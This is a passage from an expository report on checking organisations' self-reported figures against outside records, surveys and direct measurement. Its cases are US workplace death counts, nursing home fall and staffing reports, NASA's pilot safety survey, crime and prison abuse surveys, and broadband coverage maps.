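BLS first tried the idea in 1988, when it worked with the Texas health department to reconstruct the state's deaths from 1986. It found that it needed several kinds of record and could match them to one another. It also found that two years after a death, some of the people who could confirm the details had forgotten them or moved away. A second test, in Texas and Colorado in 1990, showed that the agency could collect the same information as deaths occurred. The census began in 31 states and New York City in 1991 and covered the whole country the next year.

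### How BLS builds a case

State agencies collect most of the records and share the cost with the federal government. They request death certificates, coroners' and autopsy reports, police reports and compensation claims, and search news reports. BLS obtains further records from federal agencies, such as the Coast Guard and the transportation accident investigators, and passes them to the states. The state must match each federal record of a death that belongs in the census to a case in its file, so a record with no matching case shows that the state missed a death.

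When a truck driver dies in a crash, the death certificate gives his injuries but may not mention that he was working. The police report describes the crash and may give the name on the truck, while a compensation claim shows that he was on the job. State staff match the three documents by his name and other details so that they count one death, not three. If he drove his own truck, there may be no claim, and the staff must find a different second document.

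BLS generally requires two independent documents to confirm that a death was work-related, or one document and a completed follow-up questionnaire. The questionnaire can go to the employer, but also to the doctor or coroner who certified the death, or to the relative or other informant named on the certificate. BLS's methods statement, *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries* (2019), estimates that about 15 percent of deaths need a questionnaire to confirm the link to work or fill in missing facts. BLS counts all reports on a death from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, as a single document, because two forms from the same investigation do not confirm each other.

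Searching many sources helps avoid missing deaths, while requiring two documents helps avoid counting deaths unrelated to work. These aims conflict when a death has only one document, because a strict rule would exclude it even though it may well be work-related. BLS and the state therefore review each such case and keep it if the document is convincing enough, as they did for 34 deaths in 2024.

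State agencies collect more than 20,000 documents a year, about four for each death, according to BLS. For the 2024 count they reviewed over 25,500. BLS's *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) reports 5,070 deaths that year, down 4 percent from 5,283 in 2023, and a rate of 3.3 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers. BLS's *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026) shows that annual totals since 2015 have stayed between 4,764 and 5,486, a much narrower range than that of the 1980s estimates.

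The total still depends on a definition, but here the statisticians choose it. They include homicides, suicides and drug overdoses at work, which together made up 1,143 of the deaths in 2024, but exclude deaths on an ordinary commute. They also include deaths of workers whom OSHA does not protect, so the census total will exceed a count of deaths under OSHA's authority even when both are correct.

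The largest exclusion is illness. A miner who dies of lung disease at 70 has a death certificate, but the disease may have begun decades earlier and smoking may have contributed. BLS considers a complete annual count of such deaths infeasible and does not attempt one. The census therefore cannot show how many people die because of their work, and occupational disease may kill many more people than accidents do.

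In 1994 and 1995 several groups of safety experts, including the National Safety Council, endorsed the census as the official count. The Council had been publishing its own estimate, so its endorsement is good evidence that the controversy subsided, as the Keystone group had hoped. It is weaker evidence that the count is complete, because a group can accept a count because of its method without being able to find the deaths it omits.

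### Estimating the cases that two lists both missed

Statisticians can estimate the number of missing cases from how much two lists overlap. Suppose a state has a list of 60 work deaths from death certificates and a list of 50 from insurance claims, and 30 people appear on both. Together, the lists name 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different people.

List B can serve as a test of list A. Of the 50 people on list B, 30 are also on list A, so list A found 60 percent of them. If list A also found 60 percent of all the deaths in the state, its 60 cases are 60 percent of the unknown total *N*:

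60 / *N* = 30 / 50, so *N* = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

Together, the lists name 80 people, so about 20 deaths appear on neither. Statisticians call this dual-system estimation. They estimate the total number of cases by multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the number of cases on both. The US Census Bureau uses the method to estimate how many people a census missed, by comparing the census with a separate survey.

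Chance affects the estimate. Here the standard error is about 8 deaths, so a true total of 90 or 110 would be unsurprising. Longer lists shrink this error relative to the total, but they don't correct the bias caused by a false assumption.

The critical assumption is that a death on one list is no more likely than any other death to be on the second. This is often untrue of real lists. The police, an insurer and a lawyer get involved after an accident at a large factory, while none of them may get involved when a casual labourer dies on a remote farm. Suppose 100 people die, half at large firms and half in casual work, and both lists cover the large firms much better.

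| | Large firms | Casual work | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| On list A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| On list B | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| On both lists | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| Estimated deaths | 50 | 50 | 77 |

The lists are the same length as before, but they now share 39 people instead of 30. The formula gives 60 × 50 / 39, or about 77 deaths. Together the lists contain 71 different people, so a statistician would conclude that about 6 deaths were missing when the true number is 29. The estimate is too low because the easy cases tend to appear on both lists, and this overlap looks like evidence that both are nearly complete.

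Estimating deaths separately for each kind of worker solves the problem in this example. The estimates are 45 × 40 / 36 = 50 for large firms and 15 × 10 / 3 = 50 for casual work, which add up to the correct total. But the statistician must know which trait makes some deaths harder to find, and both lists must record it. The estimate for casual workers also depends on just three matches, and would have been 75 if chance had produced two.

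No calculation can recover deaths that could not have appeared on either list. If an employer hid 20 more deaths from both sources, the lists would still have 60 and 50 names with the same overlap, and the estimate would not change. The estimate can also be too high if the two lists tend to cover different people, such as claims from federal workers and claims from everyone else, because they will share few names.

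Matching errors distort the estimate too, because they change the overlap. In the first example, 30 people were on both lists and the true total was 100. If a clerk fails to match five of the 30 because of misspelt surnames, the overlap falls to 25 and the estimate rises to 120. If the clerk instead wrongly matches five pairs of different people with the same name, the overlap rises to 35 and the estimate falls to about 86. Including cases that belong on neither list also distorts the estimate. If list B included ten extra people who had died of natural causes, it would grow to 60 names and the estimate would rise to 120.

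An error of five matches therefore changes the estimate by 14 to 20 deaths, about as many as the method was meant to find. Missed matches raise the estimate, while lists that tend to include the same easy-to-find cases lower it. These two errors may cancel out and produce a plausible total that is correct only by chance.

BLS does not adjust its census in this way. It treats the annual count as complete, with no margin of error. Applying the formula to the finished file would also give a misleading result. Once state staff know of a death, they look for a second document about it, so almost every death in the file has at least two. The lists would therefore overlap almost completely, and the estimate of missing deaths would be close to zero, however many had been missed. A fair test would compare the lists as they first arrived, before anyone used one to search another.

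BLS's *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries* (2016), an earlier statement of methods, provides rougher evidence of how complete the count is. At that time, the agency published an initial count and then revised it as the states found more cases. The revisions added around 160 deaths a year on average, or about 3 percent of the total. This suggests that the first search was fairly thorough, though the revisions include only deaths that someone eventually found. BLS has since switched to a single, final release, so outsiders can no longer see how many deaths were missed at first and added later.

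### Nursing homes: staffing and payrolls

Other records can also show how accurately companies report on themselves, and have been used in two tests of American nursing homes' reports. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the two largest public health insurance programmes, publishes ratings to help families choose a nursing home. The ratings include staffing and injuries to residents, so each home has a reason to appear well staffed and safe.

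Nursing homes used to report their own staffing for a short period around their annual inspection. CMS later introduced the Payroll-Based Journal, in which homes report the hours of several kinds of staff for every day of the year, and the figures have to correspond to payroll. According to Physician's Weekly (2019), Fangli Geng of Harvard and colleagues compared payroll data from April 2017 to March 2018 with the staffing that homes had reported around their inspections in 2017 and 2018. Of the 15,399 homes studied, 70 percent had reported more direct-care staff under the old system than the payroll data showed (McKnight's, *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*). The gap was widest at for-profit homes and narrowest at government-run ones.

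Some of the 70 percent of homes may have reported their staffing accurately. In *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), an article from Vanderbilt University's medical centre (VUMC), David Grabowski, one of the researchers, offers two explanations. The old figures were self-reported and rarely audited, so some were probably inflated. Staffing was also abnormally high around inspections, so a home that brought in extra nurses for the inspector and counted them correctly reported accurate numbers for an unusual week. The study's 70 percent figure does not separate these homes from the ones that invented hours.

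Extending the reporting period to the whole year would therefore have removed part of the gap, even with no change in who kept the records. The payroll link matters for the rest, because a home that reports a nurse who was not there now needs a payroll entry to support the claim, and an auditor can compare that entry with wages paid. The home still keeps the payroll and sends in the figures, so HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the Department of Health and Human Services, describes the journal as "self-reported provider data". The journal is less independent than a death certificate and closer to a company record that can be audited.

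### Nursing homes: falls and hospital bills

Hospital bills gave the inspector general a much more independent test. Nursing home staff fill in a standard assessment of each resident at set times, including whenever a resident leaves for hospital, and report how many falls with major injury the resident has had since the last assessment. CMS calculates each home's published fall rate from these reports. When a hospital treats a resident's broken hip, it bills Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, and the nursing home has no part in writing the bill.

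HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) compared hospital claims with nursing home assessments for July 2022 to June 2023. The investigators first used diagnosis codes in the claims to find admissions for falls with major injuries, such as fractures, dislocations and certain head injuries. They then used Medicare numbers to identify which patients had been living in a nursing home when they fell, by looking for an assessment that recorded the patient's departure from a home within a day of the admission. Finally, they checked whether the home had reported at least one fall with major injury on that assessment.

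They found 42,236 falls, of which the homes had failed to report 18,369. For-profit homes left out 45 percent, non-profit homes 39 percent and government-owned homes 33 percent. The share varied more between states, from 21 percent in South Dakota to 64 percent in Washington, DC. One large home in New York had 13 such falls and reported three. Its published fall rate for long-stay residents was 1.3 percent, compared with a national average of 3.4 percent, and it had the top rating of five stars.

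The homes with the lowest published fall rates left out the largest share of their falls. Those with published rates of 2 percent or less had left out almost two-thirds of the falls that the investigators found, while those with rates of 5 percent or more had left out about one-third. This is partly because leaving out falls lowers a home's published rate, so a family using the website may well choose a home because its poor reporting makes it look safe. The overall star ratings, which draw on many other measures, were nearly unrelated to reporting. Five-star homes left out 45 percent of falls and one-star homes 43 percent.

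The investigators did not determine why homes left out serious falls, and some homes may not have known how badly a resident was hurt. A home might send a resident to hospital with a sore hip and complete its form before anyone finds the fracture. CMS expects homes to correct the form once they learn of the injury, but a short-stay patient may never return, so the home may not find out. That could help explain why homes left out 54 percent of serious falls among residents who stayed 100 days or fewer and 27 percent among those who stayed longer. The 27 percent figure is more relevant to the star ratings, because the fall rate they use covers only long-stay residents. Omitting that many serious falls is a bad record, whether homes concealed the injuries or did not know about them.

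Hospital claims also have gaps. A hospital may code the fracture but not the fall that caused it, and records from Medicare's privately run plans are often less complete than the rest. The investigators also excluded 628 claims that matched some other type of assessment. The 42,236 falls are therefore a minimum. The study uses the hospital list to test the nursing homes' list, but it does not estimate the falls missing from both, as a dual-system estimate would.

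### When a count from other people's records works

A regulator can count these events only if someone outside the regulated organisation also has a record of them. Deaths in the United States are nearly always recorded elsewhere because the law requires a certificate. A fall is recorded elsewhere only if the resident needs outside treatment. If a resident breaks a wrist in a fall and sees only the home's own staff, the home may hold the only record, which is why the inspector general studied only falls that led to a hospital stay. An AI system's harmful answer in a private conversation may likewise appear only in the developer's logs and on the user's screen.

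Whoever makes the outside record should also learn the facts independently of the regulated party. A coroner who examines a body has direct evidence of the injury, but may rely on the employer's account of what the worker was doing. A newspaper may repeat a police report, in which case both documents come from the same source. Outside records are also more reliable when the record-keeper has a strong reason of its own to be accurate. A hospital needs to describe an injury correctly to be paid for treating it, but it has less reason to record carefully how the injury happened.

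The authority must then be able to tell that two records describe the same event. The nursing home investigators could do this with Medicare numbers and dates, while the states rely mainly on names and need people to check the doubtful cases. The records must also contain the fact the authority needs. Every death certificate for lung disease has a name and a date, but few can establish that a particular job caused the disease.

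Finally, the authority needs a legal right to the records, and obtaining it can take more work than the statistics. BLS negotiates agreements with federal agencies, and its state partners negotiate with coroners, police departments and registrars under 55 sets of local rules. Many of these record-keepers provide documents only because BLS promises to use them solely for statistics. As with confidential energy returns, this promise prevents BLS from giving the documents to OSHA's investigators.

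CMS already holds both sets of records, because it receives the nursing homes' assessments and pays the hospital bills. It could have compared them at any time, but it kept publishing fall rates based only on the homes' assessments. CMS accepted HHS OIG's recommendations and plans to add hospital claims to the measure. Its expert panel split evenly between two ways of doing this. One would add falls that a home reported as minor but that the hospital claim showed had caused a major injury. The other would also add falls that the home never reported. HHS OIG still lists both of its recommendations as unimplemented, with the next update due in January 2027.

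## What do surveys of workers, residents and victims reveal that official records miss?

If a nursing home resident falls and sees only the home's own staff, there will be no hospital bill, but she may remember the fall, and an authority can ask her about it. Surveyors ask a random sample of people the same questions and use the answers to estimate how often something happens in the whole group. They draw the sample from a list called the sampling frame, so they miss anyone who isn't on it.

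The United States has surveyed pilots about dangerous incidents, households about crime and prisoners about sexual abuse. NASA stopped interviewing pilots after less than four years, and hardly anyone has used the results. The crime survey has run since the 1970s, and the government has repeated the prisoner survey several times.

### How NASA questioned pilots

In 1997 a White House commission called for cutting the rate of fatal air accidents by 80 percent within ten years. Fatal accidents were already so rare that it was hard to tell from one year's total whether flying was becoming safer. NASA, which researches aviation as well as space, wanted to count less serious events that might precede an accident, such as bird strikes and near collisions.

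The agency already collected voluntary reports from pilots, but the number of reports depends on what pilots are thinking about as well as on what happens. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009) notes that reports of planes using the wrong runway jumped in 2006, after a fatal crash in Kentucky that involved this mistake. A random sample avoids this problem because interviewers call pilots whether or not they have anything to report.

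NASA called its survey the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. Between April 2001 and December 2004, its contractor, the research institute Battelle, interviewed about 25,000 airline pilots and 5,000 general-aviation pilots, who mostly fly private and corporate aircraft. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on the Review of the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2008) gives the cost as $11.23 million.

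The researchers first studied how pilots remember events. They gave 14 pilots 96 cards, each describing an incident, and asked them to group the similar ones. The pilots tended to group incidents by cause and phase of flight, so the researchers organized the questionnaire the same way. Interviewers began by asking how many hours and flights the pilot had flown in the past 60 days. Then they read out a list of events and asked how many times each had happened on an aircraft where the pilot was a crew member.

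The 60-day period was a compromise between reliable recall and the number of interviews needed. In a small experiment, five pilots listed from memory every takeoff and landing of the past four weeks, then listed them again from their logbooks. The survey's methodologist concluded that pilots could recall routine events reliably for only about a week. But few pilots see anything unusual in a week, so asking about only one week would require many more interviews. The team tried periods of 30, 60 and 90 days and chose 60.

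NASA chose telephone interviews over postal questionnaires after a trial with about 600 pilots. The interviews cost more, at $85 each compared with $67, but 81 percent of pilots completed them, while only 70 percent returned the questionnaires. Pilots who did return the questionnaires left 4.8 percent of the questions blank.

Officials later advertised a response rate of 80 percent for the full survey, counting only the pilots whom interviewers had located and thought eligible. Interviewers never located about 24 percent of the sample. GAO calculates that including those pilots lowers the response rate to between 64 and 67 percent. This is still high for a telephone survey, but pilots who were hard to find may have had different experiences from the rest, and NASA dropped its plan to check whether they did.

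### Why thirty reports can mean thirteen bird strikes

An airliner has at least two pilots, and each may report the same bird strike. Suppose every pilot on 1,000 flights answers the survey. Of those flights, 900 are on smaller aircraft with two pilots and 100 are on wide-body aircraft with three.

| | Smaller aircraft | Wide-bodies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual flights | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
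| Actual bird strikes | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Flights reported by pilots | 1,800 | 300 | 2,100 |
| Bird strikes reported by pilots | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Actual strikes per 100 flights | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Reported strikes per 100 reported flights | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 |

Treating each report as a separate strike gives 30 strikes instead of 13. Dividing those 30 reports by the 1,000 actual flights gives a rate of 3 percent, which is far too high. The right denominator is the 2,100 flights that the pilots reported, because pilots who report the same strike also report the same flight. This gives the correct rate for each type of aircraft. The combined rate is still slightly too high, because wide-body flights have three pilots to report them and flights on smaller aircraft have two.

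One solution is to count each report from a two-pilot crew as half a strike and each report from a three-pilot crew as a third. The total is then 18/2 + 12/3 = 13, and the same weights reduce the 2,100 reported flights to the actual 1,000. Near collisions need a further correction, because two aircraft with two pilots each can produce four reports of one encounter.

Unequal sampling adds another error. Suppose the survey is three times as likely to reach a wide-body pilot as any other pilot. For every 18 strikes and 1,800 flights reported from smaller aircraft, it will collect 36 strikes and 900 flights from wide-bodies. The combined rate becomes 54 strikes in 2,700 flights, or 2 percent, although the true rate is still 1.3 percent. An analyst can correct this by calculating the rate for each type of aircraft and multiplying it by the actual number of flights of that type. One percent of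 900 flights plus 4 percent of 100 flights gives the correct total of 13 strikes.

NASA's sample did lean towards pilots of wide-body aircraft. The team drew it from the public list of licensed pilots kept by the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Since 2000, pilots had been able to remove their names from that list, and it did not show who worked for an airline. The team therefore selected pilots with certain qualifications, including a flight engineer's certificate, and ended up with too many captains and pilots of large aircraft. The sampling frame held about 37,000 names, while the country had roughly 100,000 airline pilots. NASA could have had a better frame by asking the FAA for its full list or using the pilots' union's membership list, but it wanted to stay independent of both and to respect the wishes of pilots who had opted out.

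The correction was harder because NASA had promised the pilots anonymity, so its interviewers did not ask for the date of an event or the aircraft involved. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), a review by a committee of statisticians, pilots and safety experts, found that about three-quarters of the airline pilots had flown only one aircraft model during the recall period. Analysts can assign those pilots' reports to a model, but they have to guess for the rest.

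### The leak and the refusal to publish

In October 2007 the Associated Press reported that NASA was withholding the results of a survey of pilots. *Pilots poll offers unsettling views on safety* (Beamish, 2007) cited an unnamed person who knew the results. According to that person, bird strikes, near mid-air collisions and runway incursions (an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway where it should not be) were at least twice as common in the pilots' answers as in the government's other monitoring systems.

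The news agency had been requesting the data under freedom of information law for 14 months. In the final refusal, Thomas Luedtke, a senior NASA official, wrote that publication could affect "the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of, the air carriers". He also cited pilots' confidentiality, although the survey data named neither pilots nor airlines. NASA had told Battelle to purge the data from its computers, but NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, ordered that the data be kept once the story broke.

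The leaked claim came from one anonymous source, but other documents make it plausible. The NASA Office of Inspector General reproduces a 2002 slide with a survey-based estimate that 909 airline flights a year landed without clearance from the control tower. Pilots had submitted 530 voluntary reports of such landings over the previous year.

A higher count than the FAA's does not necessarily mean that flying was more dangerous than people thought. The FAA asked pilots to report only bird strikes that caused significant damage, whereas NASA asked about all of them. By one estimate that GAO cites, up to 80 percent of bird strikes on civil aircraft never reach the FAA's database. If so, a complete count could be five times the official one, and a survey that found only twice as many would still have missed most of them. With engine failures, pilots may report what looks like a failure but mechanics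 later trace to another part, so pilots' reports would exceed the FAA's count even if everyone reported honestly.

Griffin raised a stronger objection. According to SpaceNews, he told Congress that the data implied four unplanned landings a day because of unruly passengers, and that this was not happening. Surveys are especially prone to overstate rare events. Suppose one pilot in 10,000 makes such a landing in a 60-day period, and one in 1,000 is wrongly recorded as having made one because of a misunderstood question or a typing error. The survey will find about 11 cases per 10,000 pilots instead of one. NASA had told the interviewers not to question pilots' answers, so the software had few checks to stop someone typing 33 instead of 3.

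The results were secret long before the newspaper requested them. When NASA showed early figures to the FAA in 2003, FAA officials distrusted them because they were higher than the FAA's own. That August the two agencies agreed to release nothing until working groups from government and the aviation industry had reviewed the results. The groups met twice, never received the raw data and reached no consensus. The agreement in effect gave a veto over release to the people whose figures the survey called into question. The FAA was also the agency most likely to take over the survey permanently, but NASA had no formal agreement with it to do so. In 2007 NASA gave an online version to the pilots' union, which never fully put it into use.

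After Griffin promised Congress he would release the data, NASA posted some 16,000 pages on New Year's Eve 2007. It had removed details that might identify pilots, including much of what an analyst would need.

### Two reviews with different verdicts

The two official reviews appeared in 2009, and they agree on more than their verdicts suggest.

| | GAO | National Research Council |
|---|---|---|
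| Telephone interviews | Appropriate and well tested | Appropriate |
| Sample | Reasonable for its time, but may not represent airline pilots | Biased towards wide-body aircraft |
| Questions | Carefully researched, though some were unclear | Several were vague or asked for facts pilots would not know |
| Answers | Nobody had properly checked them against other data | Many counts were implausibly large |
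| Possible uses | Historical analysis, after multiple adjustments | The public data should not be used for rates or trends |

GAO mainly checked whether the researchers had followed accepted practice, and it had access to the project's staff and records. The National Research Council also examined pilots' answers, but only in the redacted files that NASA had made public. NASA had grouped the interviews by year, for instance, so the Council could not see whether reports of icing rose in winter. Its verdict therefore applies to those files, and the value of the original data remains unsettled.

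The National Research Council's criticism of the questions is more convincing. One question was about how often the aircraft had made a "hard landing", a term that even the pilots on the committee could not agree on. Another part of the questionnaire was about "commercial" flying, and some pilots answered for Learjets and other corporate jets. This matters because risks differ greatly between kinds of flying. Between 1989 and 2008, air taxis and other small operators under a looser set of rules had more than 33 times as many fatal accidents per flight hour as scheduled airlines. If the mix of pilots in the sample changed, the survey could show a trend even though no kind of flying had become safer or more dangerous.

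GAO found that the researchers had tried near-final versions of such questions on seven active and four retired pilots and revised the wording, although the committee saw no evidence that NASA had tested how pilots understood them. The test evidently included too few people to expose every ambiguity.

Some evidence suggests that the survey could detect a large change. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the rate at which pilots said they had left the cockpit to deal with passengers fell from about 800 to 300 per 100,000 flight hours. Reported bird strikes hardly changed, as expected. This supports GAO's view that a better version could work, but it does not show that the survey estimated any particular rate correctly.

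### Crimes that the police never hear about

The National Crime Victimization Survey began in the early 1970s for a similar reason. Police statistics cover only the crimes that victims or witnesses report and the police record, so the figures can rise because people trust the police more. Census Bureau staff interview about 240,000 people aged 12 or over each year for the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics. In 2023 victims said that about 45 percent of violent crimes and 30 percent of property crimes had reached the police. Some victims who did not report thought the crime too minor, while others feared reprisals or expected no help.

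The survey handles definitions better than NASA's did. Interviewers ask respondents plain questions, such as whether anyone attacked or threatened them, and give examples of places and people to jog their memory. For each incident, they then ask what happened, where, and whether the attacker had a weapon. Statisticians use the answers to classify the crime, so victims do not need to know the legal difference between robbery and theft.

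Interviewers return to the same address every six months for three and a half years. People often remember an old event as more recent than it was, and an earlier interview helps staff recognise a crime they have already counted. NASA also tried interviewing some pilots repeatedly, but it kept names separate from answers and relied on each pilot to remember a code word that linked the interviews. It stopped the repeat interviews within the first year.

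The crime survey also corrects for double reporting. If a robber attacks three people together, the survey counts three victimisations but one incident. Each victim reports how many others there were, so statisticians can count each report as a third of an incident.

Researchers can also check the survey against police records. In 1971, researchers in San Jose, California, interviewed people who appeared in police files as recent crime victims, without telling them why they had been chosen. The victims mentioned about 90 percent of the burglaries but only about half of the assaults. When the attacker was a relative, they mentioned roughly one crime in five. The survey's questions about violence by people the victim knows have since improved, but it probably still misses many such crimes. Adding the survey to police records does not produce a complete count, because a victim who will not tell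 the police may not tell an interviewer either.

The survey and the police figures sometimes move in opposite directions. In 2022 the survey's rate of violent crime rose from 16.5 to 23.5 per 1,000 people, while the FBI first reported a fall of about 2 percent. Both could be right, because they cover different crimes. The survey includes simple assaults, which involve no weapon or serious injury, and leaves out murder, while the FBI's violent crime total does the reverse. The survey's 2022 figure includes some crimes from late 2021, because interviewers ask about the previous six months. Its rate also varies by chance, since few people in any one year's sample have suffered a violent crime.

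### Asking prisoners about sexual abuse

A prison's own records are an especially poor guide to sexual abuse. A prisoner who reports abuse may have to tell a colleague of the abuser, or keep living beside the prisoner they accused. The Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003 therefore required the Bureau of Justice Statistics to survey prisoners as part of measuring the problem.

In 2011 and 2012, more than 90,000 adults in prisons and jails took part in the third round. Each sat alone at a touchscreen and heard the questions through headphones, which kept the answers private from interviewers and guards and let people who read poorly take part. Some prisoners, chosen at random, were asked about drugs and alcohol instead, so that other people in the prison could not tell whether a particular prisoner had answered questions about abuse.

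About 4.0 percent of people in state and federal prisons and 3.2 percent of those in local jails said that another inmate or a member of staff had sexually victimised them in the past year, or since they arrived if that was more recent. That is roughly 80,000 people. The authorities running adult prisons and jails recorded about 8,800 allegations in 2011 and upheld about 900 of them after investigation.

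The survey's figure is about nine times the number of allegations, but the survey counts victims, and one person can make several allegations. The survey also covers only people in custody when the interviewers visit, while many more pass through a jail over a year, so the real gap between victims and official allegations may be larger. However, nobody investigates what prisoners say in the survey, and some may invent abuse to harm a prison they hate. The bureau discarded interviews that prisoners had finished implausibly fast and looked for contradictory answers, but these checks cannot detect a careful lie. The survey counts all sexual contact with staff, including contact the prisoner described as willing, because prisoners cannot legally consent to it.

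The survey selected prisoners from lists supplied by the prisons themselves. This was a limited weakness, because a prison has to know exactly who is inside, and leaving a known victim off the list would mean falsifying a roster that other officials use. About 60 percent of the prisoners selected took part.

### Publication and anonymity

As the 2003 law required, the bureau published separate results for named prisons and jails, and a federal panel then questioned officials from some of those with the highest and lowest rates. NASA had no such duty, and the FAA had a say in whether any results were made public. A sponsor that commits in advance to a publication date and a set of tables finds it harder to withhold an awkward result.

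However, a legal duty does not guarantee that a survey will continue. The 2003 law called for annual figures, but after 2012 the bureau did not survey adult prisoners again for more than a decade.

NASA could also have set its privacy rules before the first interview. GAO notes that other agencies let approved researchers work with sensitive individual records if they sign agreements that carry stiff penalties. The National Center for Health Statistics may withhold any figure based on fewer than five people. With rules like these, NASA could have recorded the type of aircraft for each event and protected its pilots by controlling who saw the answers. Instead, it didn't settle its privacy rules until Congress was demanding the data, and then it removed details that the analysis needed.

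### Events that nobody can report

Surveys miss events that no respondent noticed, and better privacy rules would not change that. Two aircraft may pass dangerously close in cloud without either crew seeing the other, and only radar will show it. Murder victims cannot answer a crime survey, and victims of undetected fraud do not know they have anything to report. Surveys of firms' AI use have the same weakness when a manager does not know which tools the staff use.

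Respondents may also notice an event without knowing its cause. NASA asked pilots where smoke had started, but smoke from an engine can reach the cabin through the air supply and seem to come from somewhere else. A survey can show that pilots are encountering smoke more often, but an engineer has to find the source.

Most samples are also too small to measure the rarest events reliably. NASA's researchers calculated that 8,000 interviews a year would reliably detect a 20 percent change for about half of their main safety questions. One statistician on the project estimated that studying complete engine failure would require about 40,000 pilots, more than the sampling frame contained.

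## What does measuring the thing itself add?

Radar can record a near miss between two aircraft even if neither crew noticed it. An authority that measures something directly doesn't depend on the company's records or witnesses' memories. However, each reading covers one place at one time and usually costs more than a form, so authorities mostly use measurement to test reports rather than replace them. Researchers have tested American broadband maps, official estimates of methane leaks and the reports of pollution auditors in India.

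### Broadband maps

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications in the United States, publishes a map of where people can buy high-speed internet. According to GAO's *Broadband Programs* (2025), the government divided about $42 billion in subsidies among the states based on how many locations in each state the map showed without service. A provider that overstates its coverage can therefore keep a subsidised competitor out of its area.

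Broadband providers used to report their coverage by census block, the smallest area for which the census publishes figures. GAO's *Broadband Internet* (2018) explains that the FCC counted a whole block as served if a provider could serve even one location in it. If a rural block had 40 homes and a provider could connect only one, the map showed service for all 40. The FCC wrote this definition, so even a provider that followed the instructions exactly would overstate its coverage.

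Some returns were wrong even under this rule. A small New York provider called BarrierFree claimed to serve blocks holding nearly 62 million people, almost a fifth of the US population. The FCC used this return in an early 2019 draft report that put the number of Americans without broadband at 19.4 million. Free Press, an advocacy group, noticed the error, and the FCC raised the number to 21.3 million. The correction was small because other providers served most of the people in those blocks, so checking only the national total might well have missed even a false claim this large.

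The Broadband DATA Act of 2020 made the FCC replace this system. Providers now report twice a year which individual homes and businesses they can serve, with what technology and at what advertised speed. The act also required the FCC to verify and audit these reports and to let the public challenge them. In a 2021 order, the FCC set rules for challenges, enforcement and a database of locations. Providers began filing in June 2022, and in 2024 the FCC used the new data for the first time in its regular report on broadband availability.

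Software now checks every filing for errors and odd patterns, such as an unexpectedly large change since the provider's last filing. The provider must correct or explain whatever the software flags. A check like this could have caught a small company's claim to reach a fifth of the country.

The public challenges found many errors that the software had missed. Between November 2022 and November 2023, people and organisations filed about 8 million challenges to the map's entries for homes and other fixed locations. The FCC judged that almost 4 million had enough evidence to send to the providers, who conceded about half. These concessions do not give an error rate for the map, because people challenge the entries they already doubt, and a wrong entry may survive for years where nobody knows how to challenge it.

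### Checking the providers' own websites

Most large providers have a web page where customers can enter an address and see whether they can buy service there. *No WAN's Land* (2020), by David Major, Ross Teixeira and Jonathan Mayer, used software to look up more than 19 million home addresses in nine states on the websites of nine major providers. It found that the FCC's old data overstated coverage, speeds and the choice of providers, and that it overstated coverage most in rural and minority communities.

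BroadbandNow, a commercial comparison site, later tested the new map by manually checking nearly 65,000 addresses on the websites of 11 large providers. It found overstated coverage in every state it examined and for every type of technology. The Benton Institute's *Broadband Availability Is Overstated In Every State* also cites the site's 2020 check of more than 11,000 addresses, from which BroadbandNow estimated that as many as 42 million Americans could not buy broadband. That was about twice the FCC's figure, but the estimate depends on the errors at those addresses being typical of the whole country.

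*The Efficacy of the Connect America Fund* (2024) applied the method to providers that had taken federal subsidies to serve particular homes. It estimated that they served only about 55 percent of the addresses they had certified to the government.

The result of such a study depends partly on how the researchers treat unclear answers. The Connect America researchers recorded an address as "Unknown" and left it out if the provider's website did not recognise it, but counted it as unserved if the website found it and then marked it invalid. Suppose a website shows service at 60 of 100 addresses, no service at 25 and an unclear answer at 15. The share with service is 71 percent if the researchers leave out the unclear answers, 60 percent if they count them as unserved and 75 percent if they count them as served.

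These studies lack source independence, because the provider both runs the website and files the return. They are still informative because the provider has different incentives for each. Claiming to serve a home on the federal map may keep a competitor away, but promising service on the website to a home the company cannot reach wastes an installer's visit and angers a customer. Speed tests come closer to measuring the connection itself, and *Red is Sus* (2024) uses them with other data to automatically flag doubtful claims on the new map.

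### What the 2025 audit found

GAO concluded in 2025 that the accuracy of the new map was still uncertain. The FCC had not formally evaluated whether its checks worked, and it had not written down the full procedures its staff should follow. The FCC agreed with GAO's recommendation to do both.

The FCC had started only seven audits by December 2024, because officials preferred to pursue complaints and filings that looked suspicious. From January 2023 to January 2024, its staff opened more than 900 inquiries, which led to changes in over 600 filings. This was probably a sensible way to correct errors quickly, but because the staff had chosen suspicious filings, the results are weak evidence about the filings they did not examine.

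These inquiries and audits also rely mainly on information from the provider under examination. The exception is mobile coverage, where the FCC can have a contractor drive around and test the signal. The Department of Agriculture uses a more independent method for its own rural broadband grants. It first compares the available data, then sends a field representative to the area if necessary.

The new definitions leave room for overstatement too. A provider can list a home it does not serve if it claims it could begin service within 10 business days. It also reports the speed it advertises, which may be higher than the speed customers get. NTCA (2024), an association of rural providers, describes another problem as "can serve anywhere but can't serve everywhere". For example, a wireless tower may have enough capacity for any 100 of the 500 homes within its range. The provider could truthfully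 list each home, although 400 would go without service if every household signed up.

### Methane from oil and gas sites

Methane, the main component of natural gas, is a powerful greenhouse gas. It leaks from wells, tanks and pipelines, and operators often do not know about a leak because the gas is invisible. For its national inventory, the EPA estimates much of this methane by multiplying equipment counts by published emission factors.

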